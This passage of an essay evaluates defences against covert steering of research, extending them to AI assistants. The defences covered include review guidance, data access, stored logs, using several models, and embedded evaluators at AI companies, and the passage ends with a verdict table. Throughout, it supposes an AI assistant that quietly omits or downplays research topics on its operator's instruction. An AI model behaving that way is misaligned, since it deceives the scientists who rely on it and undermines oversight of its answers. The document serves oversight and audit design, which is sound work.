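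Bero argues that scientists and universities should never sign an agreement that lets a funder block publication. Many universities have such a rule, but enforcing it requires reading the contracts. A 2018 study of 127 American academic institutions found that only a third required staff to submit consulting agreements for review, while 35% thought such reviews unnecessary. Among institutions that did review them, only 23% looked at publication rights and 19% at improper confidentiality clauses.

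A rule against sponsor control can also fail when sponsors pay indirectly. Alcohol producers helped pay for a large trial through the NIH, an arrangement that should have kept them away from its design. CODES reports that their money still seems to have influenced the design in their favour. The NIH eventually cancelled the trial.

The operator of an AI assistant can influence research long before anyone writes a paper, so it doesn't need a veto over publication. The contract that matters is therefore the university's licence for the assistant. The licence could forbid undisclosed limits on research topics, require notice of every change to the system prompt, and guarantee the right to publish audits. A university that buys access for thousands of people has some power to negotiate these terms, but not for staff who use their own accounts. The evidence on consulting agreements also gives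 little reason to expect universities to read the licence closely.

### Asking who chose the question

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and assesses them by fixed rules. Reviews matter to sponsors because policy makers read them instead of the studies. CODES cites a finding that reviews with tobacco funding were about 90 times as likely as others to conclude that passive smoking is harmless.

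The usual rules test whether each study was sound. Reviewers using CODES also consider who chose the question and which questions are missing, because rigour alone doesn't prevent a skewed agenda. Half of the nutrition reviews by Cochrane, a network known for its systematic reviews, dealt only with supplements, and 82% treated poor diet as a shortage of some nutrient rather than a result of other causes, such as which foods companies make and advertise. Even if every review were excellent, the collection would still suit food companies.

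In another example, a charity funded by the alcohol industry paid for a review of drinking among gender and sexual minorities. The review covered how common drinking was, how it changed over people's lives and what might reduce it. It left out why people in these groups drink, although other researchers had begun to study how the industry markets alcohol to them.

CODES gives reviewers several practical steps:

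- record each study's funder and its authors' affiliations, and write to authors who have not declared any
- check whether a charity or front group passed on a company's money
- compare the results of industry-funded studies with those of the rest
- search business journals and company reports as well as health databases
- judge whether the evidence is good enough to act on, instead of only listing its flaws

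The last step is a response to tobacco companies that hired experts to find fault with studies of plain cigarette packets. This step is more important now because an AI tool can produce such criticism in minutes.

Asking what is missing works even if nobody can identify a sponsor or prove intent, so it applies to AI better than disclosure does. But reviewers increasingly use AI to search, and an assistant that hides a topic from scientists could hide it from reviewers too. Before consulting an assistant, reviewers should therefore list the questions they would expect to find. Patients and campaigners can help with the list, though CODES warns that companies fund many patient groups. The guidance was developed by informal consensus, and nobody appears to have measured whether reviewers who follow it notice more gaps.

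### Documents, reasons and whistleblowers

Public archives of internal documents have done more than any other defence to expose campaigns to steer research, but usually decades too late to prevent harm. They may work less well against AI developers, which could delete the relevant records long before a court asks for them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that governments could require technology companies to release internal research after a set period, or at least to disclose which experiments they ran. Medicine already has registers of clinical trials, so others can see when a company has not published one. A similar register for AI could list the tests a developer ran on different versions of a model before choosing which to release. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that such rules might discourage companies from doing the research, but reply that a company willing to study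 its product only in secret should worry everyone. That is true, but the research might still not get done.

The rights to be given reasons and to appeal helped the humanities scholars. They would still work when a public funder screens proposals with AI, provided applicants know about the screening. Funders could tell every applicant whether software had scored the proposal, and by what criteria. They could also publish rejection rates by topic, which no applicant can work out alone, though in small fields this might reveal who had applied.

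A right to be given reasons can't help scientists who don't know that their AI assistant leaves out a topic. It could help only if the law treated a hidden limit as a breach in itself and let a regulator or university complain on behalf of all users.

Whistleblowers avoid this problem because they know what happened. Frances Haugen, for example, leaked Facebook's own research on Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health, including harmful ones. Legal protection for leakers matters more when fewer people know about the plan, because each potential leaker is more important and easier to identify. It should also cover contractors who rate a model's answers, because they may see guidance that users never will.

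### Data access and an international panel

Companies that hold the data can decide which harms outsiders are able to study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want laws that give researchers access. They see the European Union's Digital Services Act as a start, though its results are still uncertain. To protect privacy, researchers could work in physical or virtual "clean rooms", where they can analyse records but not copy them, as they already do with US census data. An independent board would decide which researchers get access.

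Earlier arrangements show why access to data is not enough. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. After they had published several papers, it emerged that the data lacked nearly half of the users with known political preferences. There is no sign that anybody left these users out on purpose, but the researchers had nothing to check the data against.

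In the joint studies of the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experimental design. The outside observer called this "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta also ran 63 temporary measures that reduced how much harmful content people saw. The reviewers and editors of one of the studies did not know about these measures when it was published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to air filters that a factory fits only while somebody is measuring its pollution.

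Giving researchers access to AI assistants' conversation records in a clean room could be very useful, because they could count how often an assistant mentioned a topic to real scientists. An audit from new accounts cannot do this. Researchers would also need the system prompts, the ranking rules and a way to check that the records were complete. Auditors could send their own prompts through ordinary accounts and see whether those conversations appeared in the records.

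Bak-Coleman and colleagues also propose an intergovernmental panel on information technology, modelled on the UN's climate panel. It would regularly assess the research and press companies to share data. But such a panel summarises existing studies, so if a company has steered scientists away from a question, the panel would find little to report, and governments might take that as reassurance. The panel could reduce this problem by publishing a list of important questions that nobody has studied and disclosing its members' ties to companies. It would also need to work faster than the climate panel, whose full assessments take several years.

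### Several models, stored logs and diverse benchmarks

A scientist can get a second opinion by putting the same question to assistants from different companies, which takes a little extra time and money. Suppose an honest assistant mentions a certain hazard in 20% of its lists of research ideas, and a steered one mentions it in 10%. If the lists are independent, a scientist who consults both will see the hazard 28% of the time, more often than with the honest assistant alone.

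Using more than one AI assistant works best against a single dishonest operator. It does little against an interest that the whole industry shares, or against unintended drift, because models from the leading companies already favour largely the same papers. Two products with different names may also run on the same model. A university that wants real independence should pair a commercial assistant with an open-weight model on its own computers, and occasionally consult a librarian.

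Stored logs help auditors because finished papers leave out much of what an AI system did. Storage would cost almost nothing. If 10,000 scientists each have 20 exchanges a day on 250 days a year, and each exchange takes up 10 kilobytes, a year of logs comes to 500 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The main problem is privacy, since the logs contain scientists' unfinished ideas. Universities, rather than developers, could hold the logs and open them to an auditor only after a specific complaint. The operator would also have to supply the system prompt for each log.

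Diverse benchmarks might reduce drift, but they are a poor defence against deliberate steering, because a company can sponsor good ones on the questions it prefers. Public funders could commission benchmarks on questions no company wants to pay for.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside assessors have recently begun to work inside AI companies, where they could see things that an external audit cannot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

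The first results were mixed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors showed that they could contradict Anthropic publicly. They agreed that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but disagreed about whether those models might have crossed an early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

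OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a narrower programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are stricter than Anthropic's. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks, OpenAI must approve each person, and they may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full, unredacted findings.

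None of these remits, as the companies and assessors describe them, mentions the steering of research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) examines whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. A model that plays down a topic because its developer told it to is not subverting those controls, so it could pass every one of Apollo's tests. Transluce comes closer, because it will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. But it will check how good those tests are, so it could easily miss steering that no test covers.

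Anthropic's arrangement with METR might cover steering with one small change, a public promise by Anthropic never to secretly reduce its models' help with any research topic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that embedded evaluators should verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", so checking that promise would arguably become part of METR's job. After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, such a promise would not be a strange request.

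Assessors looking for steering would also need evidence of intent, which they are most likely to find in staff messages. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

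The companies also choose their own assessors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports experts' concern about this, and one insider's warning that the information companies want to protect can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risks. Gyges argues that METR cannot check Anthropic at all, because Anthropic could revoke any power METR has and some of METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies, which METR itself has disclosed. That judgement seems too harsh, since METR has already contradicted Anthropic in public. Still, a company could use industrial selection here too, by inviting honest assessors who happen to study rogue models and not corporate misconduct. The present choice does have an innocent explanation, since rogue models may well be the greater danger.

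Funding for evaluators is another weak point. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

### Verdicts

| Defence | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by scientists | Fails against hidden instructions | They can't declare what they don't know, and many omit even the ties they do know about |
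| Disclosure by operators | Carries over if changed | Critics found Anthropic's hidden limit because it was in a published document, but a system prompt doesn't reveal what training did |
| Independent public funding | Carries over if changed | It helps only if funders and scientists don't all rely on the same AI |
| Rules against sponsor control | Carries over if changed | Universities would have to apply them to AI licences, and few check existing contracts well |
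| Asking who chose the question | Carries over | It needs no proof of intent, though nobody has tested the guidance in CODES |
| Public archives | Carries over if changed | Archives exposed tobacco and sugar, but AI companies may delete records within weeks |
| Rights to reasons and appeal | Carries over for grants, fails for assistants | The humanities scholars won in court, but a missing suggestion leaves nothing to appeal |
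| Whistleblower protection | Carries over | Staff exposed Meta's internal research, though fewer people need to know about steering by AI |
| Mandated data access | Carries over if changed | Social media data arrived late and incomplete, so researchers need ways to check it |
| Intergovernmental panel | Carries over if changed | It would have to report unstudied questions as well as published findings |
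| Several independent models | Carries over against one operator | Models from leading companies share many preferences |
| Stored logs | Carries over if changed | They help auditors find hidden flaws, but must include the system prompt |
| Diverse benchmarks | Fails against deliberate steering | A sponsor can pay for valid benchmarks on safe questions |
| Assessors inside AI companies | Carries over if changed | METR can publish criticism of Anthropic, but no described remit mentions steering |

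### Costs and objections

Some defences would burden honest researchers much more than companies. If a new declaration about AI tools took an hour for each of a million papers, scientists would spend about 570 working years on it. Most of the declarations would be nearly identical, and few people would read them. An operator could write one declaration for all its users, which is another reason to put the duty on operators.

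Openness can also expose researchers to attack by the people they are investigating. Reviewers normally publish their plans in advance to show that they didn't change the question to fit their results. CODES advises against this on some topics, because companies have attacked researchers and undermined their work. It suggests that reviewers lodge the plan with their funder or university and release it when the review is finished. A published plan is also weak proof of quality, since British American Tobacco published one in a journal that had a dog on its editorial board.

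Monitoring an AI assistant for steering creates a more serious danger, because it means recording what scientists ask, and whoever holds those records could learn what a whole field plans to study next. A government hostile to a topic could use the records to find the people working on it before they applied for funding. Auditors should therefore rely as far as possible on prompts they write themselves, and examine real conversations only when those tests find signs of steering.

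Well-funded companies can also follow many rules and still steer research. Meta's academic partners in the election studies cited their preregistered plans, which set out the questions and analyses beforehand, as proof that they had hidden no results, but one of the studies disclosed three dozen departures from its plan. Some journals guarantee publication before a study's authors have seen the results, but a company can analyse its data privately first and then decide whether to submit a plan. Journals have also waived independent ethics review for companies' experiments on their own users.

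Independent researchers may look less rigorous because company rules forbid them to share their data. Certification of AI assistants could also put small operators at a disadvantage. A university that runs an open-weight model for its own scientists might not be able to afford the audits and paperwork that a large developer could easily pay for. If journals then accepted only certified assistants, scientists would have to use the large developers' products. Public funders could prevent this by paying for small operators' audits, or regulators could exempt any assistant whose instructions and weights anyone can inspect.
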